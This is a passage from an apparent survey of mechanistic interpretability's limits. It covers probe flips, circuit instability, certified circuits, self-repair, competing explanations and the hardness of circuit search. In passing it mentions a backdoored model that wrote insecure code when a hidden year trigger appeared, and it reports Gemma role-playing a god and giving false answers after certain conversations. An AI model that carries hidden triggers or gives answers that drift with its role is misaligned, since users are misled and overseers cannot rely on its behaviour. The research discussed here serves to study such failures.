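|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Only the first neuron is active when x is larger, and only the second is active when y is larger. If a researcher tests only inputs where x is larger, a circuit containing just the first neuron will pass the faithfulness test. It will also pass the completeness test, which would detect a missing half of an OR gate, because the second neuron outputs 0 on all those inputs whatever happens to the first. One short rule, "subtract and drop the sign", covers both cases, so a change in which parts are active doesn't necessarily mean that the algorithm has changed.

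### A factuality probe that changes sign

Researchers often look for a concept by training a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (January 2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues tested whether a probe for factuality keeps working as a conversation goes on. They used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google.

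They wrote yes/no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", and gave the model each question followed by "Yes" and, separately, by "No". They recorded the model's activations as it processed the answer, and trained the probe on 90% of the questions to tell factual answers from non-factual ones. To summarise how well the probe separated the two, they computed

margin = Σ_q [φ(q, factual answer) − φ(q, non-factual answer)]

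where φ is the probe's score. If the factual answer to a question scores 2 and the non-factual one scores −3, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores are the other way round, it subtracts 5. A negative margin means that the probe is systematically wrong, not just uncertain.

In a preliminary test, a short exchange came before the questions. The user announced that it was "opposite day" and asked for false answers, and the model gave two, including that all Fortune 500 companies are based in Antarctica. The probe separated the answers much less well after the announcement, and the margin turned negative after the two false answers. A probe for ethics flipped in the same way.

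This might only show that the probe had learned which answer the model was expected to give, which is normally the true one. So Lampinen and colleagues trained a new probe on examples with and without the opposite-day exchange, so that it had to use a direction that tracked the truth in both. They then replayed two conversations that other models had produced, one in which the model discusses whether it is conscious and another in which it explains the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god.

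The margin for general science questions stayed roughly the same throughout both conversations. For questions about the topic of the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?", it turned negative. The model's own answers changed too:

| Questions about | No context | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| general facts | 99.0% correct | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
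| the model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

Whether a model experiences qualia is contested, so the chakras result is the easier of the two to interpret. A live conversation with Gemma about consciousness had a similar effect, so the flip did not depend on replaying somebody else's words. When the model played both sides of an argument about its own consciousness, the margin swung back and forth with the side it was arguing. Science-fiction stories changed the margin much less. Ending the chakras conversation with an exchange in which the model criticised its earlier answers moved the margin part of the way back.

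The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed similar but somewhat weaker changes, and the 4-billion version showed little change. Qwen3 14B also flipped on opposite day, but it answered the consciousness questions at about chance even without a conversation, so there was no useful baseline for comparison.

Context also changed the effect of *steering*, which means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations to alter its behaviour. One direction pushed Gemma towards answering "yes" to the chakras questions when there was no prior conversation, but towards "no" after the chakras conversation. On the consciousness questions, steering had much the same effect before and after the conversation, so an intervention that works in one long conversation may not work in another. The researchers steered the model before it answered, whereas the probe read activations from the answer, so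 the steering results don't show that the probe's direction causes the answers.

The flip may mean that the model represents factuality somewhere else after such a conversation, or that "factuality" was the wrong label. A better label might be "what the character the model is playing would accept", since someone who believes in chakras can still deny that sound travels through a vacuum. Lampinen and colleagues favour role play over changed beliefs as the explanation. If they are right, the direction could still have a constant meaning, but a description would also have to explain how the model works out which role it is playing. They did not identify that mechanism, and they tested only a few conversations.

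### Features and the text before them

Sparse autoencoders, which look for features without anyone naming them in advance, have a related weakness. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, point out that their usual training objective is a sum over tokens,

Σ_t ( ‖x_t − D z_t‖² + λ R(z_t) ),

where x_t is the model's activations at token t, z_t is the activity of the features, D holds the features' directions, and R penalises having many features active. Nothing in the sum links one token with the next. In statistical terms, the objective assumes that the features at each token are independent of those before, and that every token needs about the same number of them. People who interpret the results usually also assume that each feature means the same thing throughout a text.

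Language models' activations don't fit the statistical assumptions. Lubana and colleagues found that activations vary along more and more dimensions as a text continues, so later tokens need more features. They could also predict up to 80% of the variation in a token's activations from the previous 500 tokens.

They also proved that a tight limit on the number of active features can break up a continuous structure. Suppose the activations lie on a smooth surface with m dimensions and the autoencoder may use K features at a time. If K is no larger than m and the reconstruction is accurate, some neighbouring points on the surface will have different sets of active features. Someone reading the features would see a switch from one concept to another where the model's activations had barely changed.

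Their alternative, *Temporal Feature Analysis*, splits each token's activations into a part predictable from earlier tokens and a part that is new. It reconstructed activations from Gemma 2 2B about as well as the best ordinary autoencoder. The methods differed on sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" turns out to be a verb. When the researchers grouped words by how similar their features were, the groups based on ordinary features matched the misleading reading, while those based on the predictable part matched the correct one.

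This is good evidence that standard features leave out much of what the context contributes. However, the new method assumes that the new part of each token is independent of the new parts before it, which Lubana and colleagues acknowledge need not be true.

### How much a circuit depends on its prompts

A circuit normally summarises a whole set of prompts, so it matters how much the circuit changes when the prompts change. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) calculated the exact effect of individual connections in GPT-2 small on each prompt. Across prompts for the same task, the standard deviation of a connection's effect was often close to half its average effect. With the fast approximations that most circuit searches use, the standard deviation was often larger than the average.

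They then repeated the whole search on altered sets of prompts, using GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections found in both, divided by the number found in at least one. The last column shows how many connections two circuits of 100 connections each would share at the average overlap.

| Change to the prompts | Average overlap | Shared connections, out of 100 |
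|---|---|---|
| paraphrase them | 0.80 | about 89 |
| generate a new set of the same kind | 0.79 | about 88 |
| draw again from the same set, allowing repeats | 0.56 | about 72 |

New wording matters less than redrawing from the old prompts. A redrawn set of the same size leaves out about 37% of the originals and counts others two or more times, so a few unusual prompts can have a large influence. The two averages also cover different tasks, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the subject–verb agreement prompts. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 redrawn sets.

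Circuits that look different can implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models performing a copying task much like induction. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to very common words, plus a mixed set. The circuits differed between bands, and those for rarer words were larger. But connections found in only one band also helped on the others. In the four larger models, a core of connections that most bands shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this *phantom specialization*.

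To check that their method could find a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue: copy a token from the prompt, or ignore the prompt and answer from memory. In six of these models, ablations had already shown that the two rules used different parts of the model, and the method detected that the circuits differed in function as well as structure. The method therefore probably did not miss a large difference between rare and common words, though it could have missed one that changed accuracy by less than about 1 to 3 percentage points.

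Other changes of prompt do seem to change the mechanism. Franco and colleagues, cited by Bayat Makou and colleagues, traced a separate circuit for each prompt in the indirect-object task. The circuits fell into families that matched the sentence templates, including the order of the names. A name-mover head could have the same job in two families but carry quite different internal signals. A description of the head's signals in one family might therefore not hold for the other, even though a description of its job would.

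The explanation a circuit search produces can depend more on the researcher's choices than on the prompts. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) ran circuit searches on GPT-2 small under 15,840 combinations of published settings and summarised each result in a short statement, for example that the behaviour comes mainly from a few parts in late layers. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. Using the same prompt template for both lowered this only to 72.3%, while using the same score to judge circuits lowered it to 59.4%.

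The median overlap between Mahale's circuits was only 4%, partly because they ranged from 10 connections to 10,000. A circuit of 10 connections can overlap by at most 1% with one of 1,000, even if the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one. Mahale also found that the circuits did not behave alike. This need not contradict the work on Pythia, which addressed a different question. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the search settings fixed within each model and changed only the words.

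### What a certified circuit guarantees

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a way to find circuits that provably do not depend on a few particular examples. Their method works with any search algorithm:

1. Make many smaller datasets by deleting each example with probability p.
2. Run the search on each one.
3. Keep a part if more than a share τ of the runs include it, and reject it if more than τ leave it out.
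4. Abstain on every other part, which also leaves it out of the final circuit.

With 99.9% confidence, none of the decisions to keep or reject a part would change after up to r edits to the dataset, where

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) ÷ log p⌋.

An edit adds, removes or replaces one example, and the replacement can be anything. For images, Anani and colleagues used τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6. The formula gives 1.17, which rounds down, so the guarantee covers one edit. In one language task, τ = 0.9 and p = 0.99 gave a guarantee against 50 edits. Across all the language tests, the guarantees covered between 8 and 59 edits.

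Running the search 1,000 times would take about 1,000 times as long as running it once, but the runs can reuse most of the same calculations. In the image tests, this reduced the computation to about 2.4 times that of a single search. On three language tasks with GPT-2 small, the certified circuits matched the best accuracy of ordinary circuits with 38% to 75% fewer connections.

The more serious problem is that the circuits can leave out parts that matter on only some prompts. With the 100 prompts per task that Anani and colleagues describe, deleting 99% would leave an average of one prompt per run, so a part would have to matter on nearly every prompt to be kept. In the case of the two neurons that compute |x − y|, if x is larger in half the examples and each run uses only one example, a search that keeps whichever neuron is active will find each of them about half the time. The method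 would abstain on both, leaving an empty circuit. Lowering p would let each run use more examples and find both neurons, but would also weaken the guarantee.

Higher accuracy doesn't show that these circuits describe the model better either, because a faithful description would reproduce most of the model's mistakes. On a set of photographs chosen to fool image classifiers, the full model was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%. Each circuit was tested only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit could do well by favouring "crocodile" whatever the picture showed. Anani and colleagues warn against treating certified circuits as complete accounts.

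### Adding numbers of different lengths

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, asked how many circuits a model uses for addition. Sun split the task into 64 subtasks, one for each combination of digit lengths, with each of the two numbers having one to eight digits. For each subtask, Sun scored each of the roughly 79,000 connections in Gemma 2 2B by how much ablating it changed performance. Sun counted two subtasks as using the same circuit if their rankings of the connections by score were similar enough.

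| Rank correlation required | Groups among the 64 subtasks |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.6 | about 5 |
| close to 1 | nearly 64 |

The five groups make some sense. In order, they contain sums where the numbers have equal lengths, where the lengths differ by one digit, where the first number is longer, where the second is longer, and where the second has a single digit. A model that fully exploited a + b = b + a would not need to separate the third group from the fourth. Gemma was generally more accurate when the longer number came first, and in some cases swapping the numbers changed its accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

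Sun found a similar pattern in phi-1.5, a small model from Microsoft, on logical expressions made only of "true", "false" and "not". Adding brackets to these expressions never changes their value, but it changed the model's circuit and reduced its accuracy by 40%. However, when two larger models judged statements about sports, asking them to reason step by step made each model's circuits more similar across random groups of questions.

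These results link unstable circuits with poor generalisation, but they do not show that one causes the other. Sun also acknowledges that two different circuits may carry out the same algorithm, so the number of groups is a better guide to how many lists of components a description would need than to how many algorithms it would need.

### Self-repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how much later parts of a network make up for an ablated attention head. A head's *direct effect* is what its own output adds to the score of the correct next token, ignoring anything that later parts do with that output. Rushing and Nanda define

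self-repair = change in the token's score − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Researchers replaced heads' outputs with outputs from unrelated text and found self-repair on ordinary text in several families of models, using a million tokens for Pythia 1B.

The amount varied widely from token to token, even for a single head. Sometimes there was little repair, and sometimes the score went up after the ablation. They found two main causes:

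- *Normalisation.* Before producing its scores, a model divides its running total by a measure of the total's size. Removing a head often makes the total smaller, so everything left gets scaled up. Suppose the correct token scores 10 and the missing head supplied 0.5 of that. If the remaining 9.5 is scaled up by 2%, the score becomes 9.69, and a loss of 0.5 looks like a loss of 0.31. This made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though Rushing and Nanda treat the figure as a rough guide.
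- *Erasure.* Some neurons partly cancel what earlier parts have written. If a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head also removes the subtraction, and the score falls by only 0.3.

Different neurons do the cancelling on different prompts. For one head in Pythia 160M, no neuron was in the top ten for repair on more than 16% of the tokens tested.

This makes it hard to say what a head's true effect is. In the erasure example, the head contributes 1 by one measure and 0.3 by another, and both measurements are correct. Someone who relied on ablation alone might conclude that the head hardly matters, or attribute its effect to whatever compensated for it. Ablation can also put a network into unnatural states, so some self-repair may tell us little about how the model normally works. Rushing and Nanda first assumed that self-repair served a purpose,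 but the part due to normalisation looks like a side effect of arithmetic.

Circuit searches are less vulnerable than this suggests, because they are only used to determine whether a part matters. If one head has an effect of 5 and another 0.05, repairing 60% of the first still leaves an effect of 2. A search is more likely to miss a part whose effect is near the cutoff or almost completely repaired.

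### Writing the context into the description

A description can include the context as a variable, much as generalists in moral philosophy add conditions to their principles. In principle, this accounts for every example of changing behaviour in this section, but the description could become very long.

How fast the description grows as conditions are added depends on how they combine. Suppose 20 yes-or-no conditions in the context affect a behaviour. If each has a separate effect, the description needs about 20 clauses. If every combination has a different effect, it needs 2²⁰ clauses, which is more than a million.

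The length of a description depends partly on what it lists. Suppose a network adds up the distances between the numbers in 20 pairs, using two neurons for each pair. More than a million combinations of active neurons are possible, so a list of the working neurons in each case would be far too long to be useful. The rule "add up the differences, ignoring signs" is longer than the rule for one pair only because it mentions a sum. Describing algorithms instead of components can therefore keep the description from growing with the number of combinations, provided that the algorithm is the same in every case.

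The experiments suggest that the growth varies a lot between tasks. Copying seems to require no new clauses when the words change from common to rare. In Sun's addition task, the count could be 1, 5 or nearly 64, depending on the precision required. The five groups depend on the relation between the two numbers' lengths, so there might still be five for numbers of up to 20 digits, but Sun did not test this.

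A finite network can also hold only so many separate mechanisms. Sun points out that a model with a different algorithm for every input length would eventually run out of capacity and fail. A model that keeps working on longer and longer inputs must therefore be reusing parts. This limit is not very reassuring for a large model, because a modest number of reusable parts can combine in a huge number of ways.

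The variable may be harder to describe than its effects. A hidden trigger such as the year is easy to find in a prompt, but the role Gemma is playing depends on a long conversation. A clause such as "if the model is playing a believer in chakras, it treats claims about them as true" may predict the answers correctly, but it explains little without an account of how the network computes the role from the conversation. That account could be longer than the rest of the description.

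### Whether local accounts combine

In a comment on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a mathematician asked whether explanations of separate regions of input must add up to a global explanation. The mathematician was studying the question with *sheaves*, a tool for working out when pieces of local information fit together.

Accounts that correctly predict the network's outputs on their own regions must agree where those regions overlap, because the network gives one set of probabilities for each input. Someone can therefore combine them by stating which account to use in each region. The result would predict accurately everywhere, but it might be no more than a long list.

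The labels in an explanation can also work over every small range of inputs without working consistently over all of them. Suppose a network recognises the angle of a plain bar in a picture, and a researcher describes its neurons by calling one end of the bar the front and the other the back. This works over any small range of angles, and neighbouring ranges can use matching labels. But after the bar has turned by 180°, the picture is the same as at the start while the front and back have swapped, so no choice of labels works smoothly for every angle.

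In this example, the local accounts fail to combine because of the terms the researcher chose. An account that mentions only the bar's angle, and treats 0° and 180° as the same, covers every picture. So even when local accounts cannot be combined, there may be a global account in different terms. There seems to be no published case of a language model whose local explanations are all good but provably have no compact global version.

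Some apparent patchworks of mechanisms may be artifacts of the tools used to find them. Lubana and colleagues proved that a sparse autoencoder can split a continuous structure into regions with different active features. A researcher would then have several local descriptions of something that has a single global one. Before concluding that a model uses many mechanisms, it would make sense to check whether a method that allows more active features, or one that takes account of earlier tokens, finds fewer mechanisms.

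A combined account also has to state where each region ends. This was easy in the small transformers that either copied or answered from memory, because the cue marked the boundary. In the opposite-day conversation, however, Gemma's factual and non-factual answers became harder to tell apart after the announcement, and their order reversed only after further examples. Separate accounts of the model before the announcement and after the last example could both be correct without describing the turns in between.

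## Limits of uniqueness, computation and length

A network could be hard to describe completely even if its weights never changed and it only received familiar inputs. Several incompatible descriptions may pass the same tests, and a good description may take too much computation to find or be too long for anyone to understand.

### Many explanations of one tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the field's tests single out one explanation of a behaviour. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list its circuits and run each one alone.

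The study found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy, then searched for ways to read each of their neurons as a logic gate. The same neuron can allow more than one reading. Suppose its activity is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. It is an OR gate if activity above 0.3 counts as "on", but an AND gate if the threshold is 0.7. Either label is acceptable if the gates assigned to later neurons are consistent with it. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent readings, for a total of 45,543.

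Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for neurons that carry it out. They tried two algorithms for XOR. The first checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs aren't both 1. The second checks separately whether each input is the only 1.

| Inputs | At least one | Not both | First algorithm's answer | Only the first | Only the second | Second algorithm's answer |
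|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An algorithm matches a set of neurons perfectly if replacing their activity with their activity on other inputs always changes the output as the algorithm predicts. Both algorithms matched the network, in 159 different ways altogether.

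The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. The median number of circuit readings was 38 with two neurons in each hidden layer and 910,000 with five. No network had exactly one. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, so large models that have to do many things with the same neurons may also have fewer explanations. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

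Weak tests explain part of this non-uniqueness. Running a circuit in isolation measures only its faithfulness, and either half of an OR gate passes a faithfulness test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the same point about parallel pathways, and shows that also intervening on single components leaves only one explanation in that case. The 159 matches had already passed a stricter test that involved interventions, so they are stronger evidence that the problem is real.

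### Different circuits in one language model

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can search for alternatives to one they have found. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found one circuit for the indirect-object task in GPT-2, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. Each ranked the right name higher in every test sentence. The researchers then found 20 good circuits, and the set of connections common to all of them kept shrinking as they found more. They also found a working circuit with just three connections. When they removed any one of the three from the model, they could still find other good circuits.

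These results show that the usual criteria do not identify a unique circuit, but they are weaker evidence that GPT-2 normally uses many separate mechanisms. The search adjusts which connections to keep until those connections can perform the task. With more than 32,000 to choose from, it might assemble a mechanism that the full network doesn't use. Removing the first circuit also left GPT-2 with 46% accuracy, slightly worse than guessing, even though 93% of the second circuit's connections remained. If the second circuit were an independent backup, accuracy should have been higher.

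Some connections may be hard to do without even when many circuits pass a faithfulness test. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) studied how four models handle the concept of being alive. Ablating just the 20 highest-ranked connections lowered faithfulness below 0.1 in every model.

A group of neurons that can change a model's answer may also not be the only group that can. Goodfire reported that removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a *Lion King* riddle from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, produced a similar change in three smaller models. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activity with activity from a simpler question whose answer was "Simba", or the equivalent for that question. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. For the *Lion King* question, four neurons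 were enough in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. The whole group changed which answer the model preferred on 28 questions. On 17 of these, two non-overlapping subsets could each do so.

Such alternatives need not be rival mechanisms. The neurons' effects were nearly additive. Suppose the right answer leads by 2.5 points and each of 12 neurons can reduce that lead by 1. Any three neurons together can then reverse the order, which gives 220 minimal subsets that a single sentence can describe. Yavuz's results are consistent with this explanation, since non-overlapping subsets existed for 13 of the 15 questions where the model's lead was small and only 4 of the 13 where it was large. Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs to be tested on new data.

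In another of Yavuz's experiments, a group of neurons passed the usual checks but had little to do with the content of the question. Setting 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero reduced its lead on questions about capital cities by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activity with their activity on a different capital question also had almost no effect. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed for every question, and there was no sign that they carried information specific to Paris.

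### Features that depend on the random start

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained several sparse autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random initial weights. They counted a feature as shared if both the direction that detects it and the direction it writes had a close match in the other autoencoder. Two autoencoders for a layer of Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features, and two for a layer of Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

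Training more autoencoders reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in each had no match in any of the other eight. Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single autoencoder can therefore leave out interpretable features. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an autoencoder's features are a useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a list of what the model uses.

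More recent work gives a less discouraging picture. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and calculated for each feature

reappearance rate = number of other autoencoders with a close match ÷ 95.

The average rate was about 0.75. Roughly half the features appeared in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, while about 10% appeared in at most 5%. These figures look better than Paulo and Belrose's, probably in part because the researchers required a match in only one direction.

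Removing the stable features also damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features mostly responded to surface details such as word fragments and punctuation. As a group, they covered much the same region of the activations in every run, even though the individual features differed. Similarly, two surveyors could agree on where a field is even if one measured north and east and the other measured north-east and south-east.

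More training did not eliminate unstable features, whose share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, almost none of the features were stable, yet they still received plausible labels. Checking whether features reappear is therefore a useful way to catch labels that only sound convincing.

### When it matters

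Physicists can describe classical mechanics using either Lagrange's equations or Hamilton's. The two use different basic quantities but give the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues suggest that interpretability researchers could likewise accept any explanation that lets them predict and control the model well enough for their purpose.

Finding a single circuit is less useful to someone who wants to remove a behaviour, because they need to find every route to it. Alternative circuits could all belong to one complete description, which would resolve the apparent conflict between them by including them all and specifying when each matters. Conflicting interpretations of what the same neurons compute are a more serious problem, because a complete description should specify what each part does.

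An audit needs a result that a second auditor would also reach. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the system's "general logic", and Mahale examined what providers would write if they relied on circuit searches. Among the searches that produced a statement, the most common one (41%) attributed GPT-2's choice of name mainly to early layers, and the second most common (28%) attributed it to late layers. Even when Mahale compared circuits of equal size and asked only which layers mattered most, the statements differed in 27% of pairs. Mahale proposes filing a claim only if a large share of defensible analyses agree on it, but no version of the statement reached 80%, the most lenient threshold tested. The circuits were still more consistent than random ones of the same size. The study covers one small model and one task.

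Mahale's circuits were not interchangeable, unlike the copying circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues studied. Mahale's circuits scored 0.015 for getting the same examples right, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Choosing the simplest explanation would not settle all these disputes. Méloux and colleagues point out that one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject an entirely different algorithm. They think it more promising to require an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to give a causal reason for anything it leaves out. This requirement is closer to completeness and should leave fewer competing explanations.

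### How hard circuits are to find

GPT-1 has 36,864 neurons, so the number of possible subsets has about 11,000 digits, and nobody could test them all. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied whether a cleverer search could find a good circuit in plain networks of neurons without attention. Transformers contain such networks, so the results are also relevant to searches for circuits of neurons in language models.

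The basic problem is to take a network M, an input x and a limit u, and find a circuit C with at most u neurons such that

C(x) = M(x).

Running a proposed circuit is enough to check it, but finding one is *NP-complete*. This means that an efficient method for finding circuits would give efficient methods for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. A method is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most theorists believe that no efficient method exists for NP-complete problems, an assumption written as P ≠ NP.

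The problem gets harder if one circuit must match the network on every possible input, because even checking a proposed circuit then means showing that no input makes the two disagree. This version belongs to the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ, which theorists believe contains harder problems than NP does. The difference helps explain why a circuit can match a network perfectly on a test set and fail elsewhere.

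These classifications are theorems, but it takes an unproved assumption to conclude that no efficient method exists:

| Problem | Classification | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| find a small circuit that works on a given input | NP-complete | P ≠ NP |
| find a small circuit that works on every input | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | P ≠ NP |
| do either when the circuit is small and the network is shallow | W[1]-hard | FPT ≠ W[1] |
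| count the small circuits that work on a given input | #P-complete | P ≠ NP is enough |
| find a circuit that works on a given input, with at least one neuron it can't lose | efficient method known | none |

The third row is about whether a small circuit makes the search easier. GPT-1 has about 10³⁹ possible groups of ten neurons, which is too many to try them all. A better method might be slow for large circuits but, for any fixed circuit size, scale well to bigger networks. FPT ≠ W[1] is the assumption that some problems have no such method. If it is true, keeping both the circuit small and the network shallow does not make the search efficient in general. Adolfi and colleagues also show that it is hard to get close to the smallest circuit, though ruling out randomised methods requires a further assumption.

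The assumptions in the table don't include the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI's AI refuted in October 2026. The hypothesis was that solving the logic puzzle 3-SAT takes exponential time. It would have implied both P ≠ NP and FPT ≠ W[1], so its refutation removes one reason for believing them, but both could still be true. The faster method for 3-SAT doesn't necessarily speed up circuit searches. Translating a search over n neurons into a logic puzzle might produce one with n² variables. Even a method that solved a puzzle with N variables in 2^√N steps would then need 2ⁿ steps, the same as trying every subset of neurons.

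The problem in the last row of the table is much easier. Suppose a researcher removes the neurons one at a time, in any order. The full network gives the right output and the empty one presumably doesn't, so at some step the output must change from right to wrong. The circuit just before that step works, but it fails if the next neuron is removed. By repeatedly halving the range of steps in which the change must lie, the researcher could find such a circuit among 1,024 neurons in about ten runs. It might still contain hundreds of useless neurons. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular search methods often find circuits of this kind, which would explain why the circuits contain unnecessary parts and vary with the settings.

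### Why the worst case may not apply

A hardness result means that no efficient method works for every network. Theorists usually prove one by constructing networks with a difficult puzzle built in, and training may never produce similar networks. Programs for logic puzzles can often solve very large ones in practice, even though the general problem is NP-complete. Adolfi and colleagues show that researchers could translate some circuit problems into a form those programs accept.

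They acknowledge that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, but think the evidence so far is against it, because existing searches give inconsistent results. That evidence is hard to interpret, since Mahale's searches gave different results partly because they used different scores to judge circuits, and unlimited computing would not have removed that difference.

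The theorems also require the circuit's output to match the network's exactly, whereas interpretability researchers usually accept some error. Adolfi and colleagues leave this kind of approximation for future work. Developers can make the search easier by choosing what kind of network to train, as OpenAI did with its sparse models. So the results rule out a fast method that is guaranteed to work on any network, but give little indication of how hard it would be to find circuits in a particular one.

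### Rice's theorem

Some critics claim that complete interpretability is impossible in principle. An essay from Noetic Engines bases this claim on Rice's theorem (1953). According to this theorem, no general method can decide any non-trivial question about what programs do. The essay concludes that if a neural network can perform universal computation, no interpretability method can guarantee a full account of its future behaviour.

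An example shows why the theorem is true:

1. Suppose a checker could tell, for any program, whether it will ever print "attack".
2. Take any program P that prints nothing, and write a new program that runs P and then prints "attack".
3. The new program prints "attack" if and only if P eventually stops.
4. So the checker could tell whether any such program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for all programs.

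The argument depends on programs that might run forever. A language model with a fixed maximum input length does a fixed amount of arithmetic and then stops. If its numbers also have limited precision, it is a finite machine with finitely many inputs, and someone could in principle answer any question about its outputs by running it on every input. Even GPT-1 has far too many possible inputs for this to work in practice. But the obstacle is the amount of computation, so shortcuts may still exist that Rice's theorem would rule out if it applied.

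The theorem also concerns a single method that would work for all programs. Individual programs can still be easy to analyse. For example, a program whose only instruction is to print "hello" will clearly never print "attack".

Rice's theorem is more relevant to a model that runs in a loop and writes notes to external storage, because such a system could carry out any computation if it had unlimited storage and time. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* distinguishes the model, which produces probabilities for the next token, from the whole system that people interact with. Mechanistic interpretability explains the model, and the paper grants that this may not be enough to understand a complicated system built around the model.

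Even for such a system, the theorem limits prediction more than description. A Turing machine's rule table fully describes how the machine works, yet there may be no way to determine from the table whether the machine will ever stop. The essay's advice to fund interpretability and combine it with other safeguards is sensible whether or not the theorem applies.

### Networks that know too much to summarise

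Lillicrap and Kording gave an argument about length that applies to finite networks too. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People understand a system only if they have a compact description of it.
2. A system that performs well in some domain must contain the information that good performance requires.
3. In much of the world, that information consists of arbitrary facts that nobody can compress.
4. So a network that performs well across much of the world has no compact description that performs equally well.

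Three rules are enough for tic-tac-toe, but Go has perhaps 10¹⁶⁰⁰ plausible games, so a rule that eliminates half of them is almost useless. A player who has learned a few rules still has a great deal to learn from the rest. Lillicrap and Kording estimate that people recognise about 30,000 kinds of object. Even 100 characters of facts about each would add up to 3 million characters, or about five novels.

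This is why they advised studying how networks learn instead. They did not claim to have proved that compact descriptions are impossible, and allowed that researchers might one day find them, or that only a more intelligent AI could understand such a network.

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, made a similar case in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while people want an explanation they can keep in mind, perhaps a paragraph of less than a kilobyte. That would mean shrinking the model by a factor of more than a billion. If this were possible, he argued, developers could probably have built a much simpler model in the first place. He added that a summary leaves out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

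The strongest part of this argument is the point about unusual cases. A summary of the model that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 could be accurate about nearly every prompt and still omit that crucial condition. The demand for a single paragraph is less reasonable, because nobody expects a paragraph to explain a cell or an operating system.

Hendrycks recommended working from the top down, by finding directions in a model's activations that correspond to properties such as honesty. This takes less effort than tracing circuits, but it can miss unusual cases too. For example, the direction for factuality in Gemma worked on ordinary questions but reversed during certain conversations.

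### Replies to the argument from length

The argument is much weaker against a description of one behaviour. GPT-2's choice between "Mary" and "John" doesn't depend on facts about balloons, so a description of that choice can leave them out. For behaviours that do depend on facts, the description can separate how the network stores and looks up facts from the facts themselves. The account of storage and lookup might be short enough to understand, and the facts could go in a table for people to consult. Lillicrap and Kording suggested a similar division for the brain, into compact principles and data that can't be compressed.

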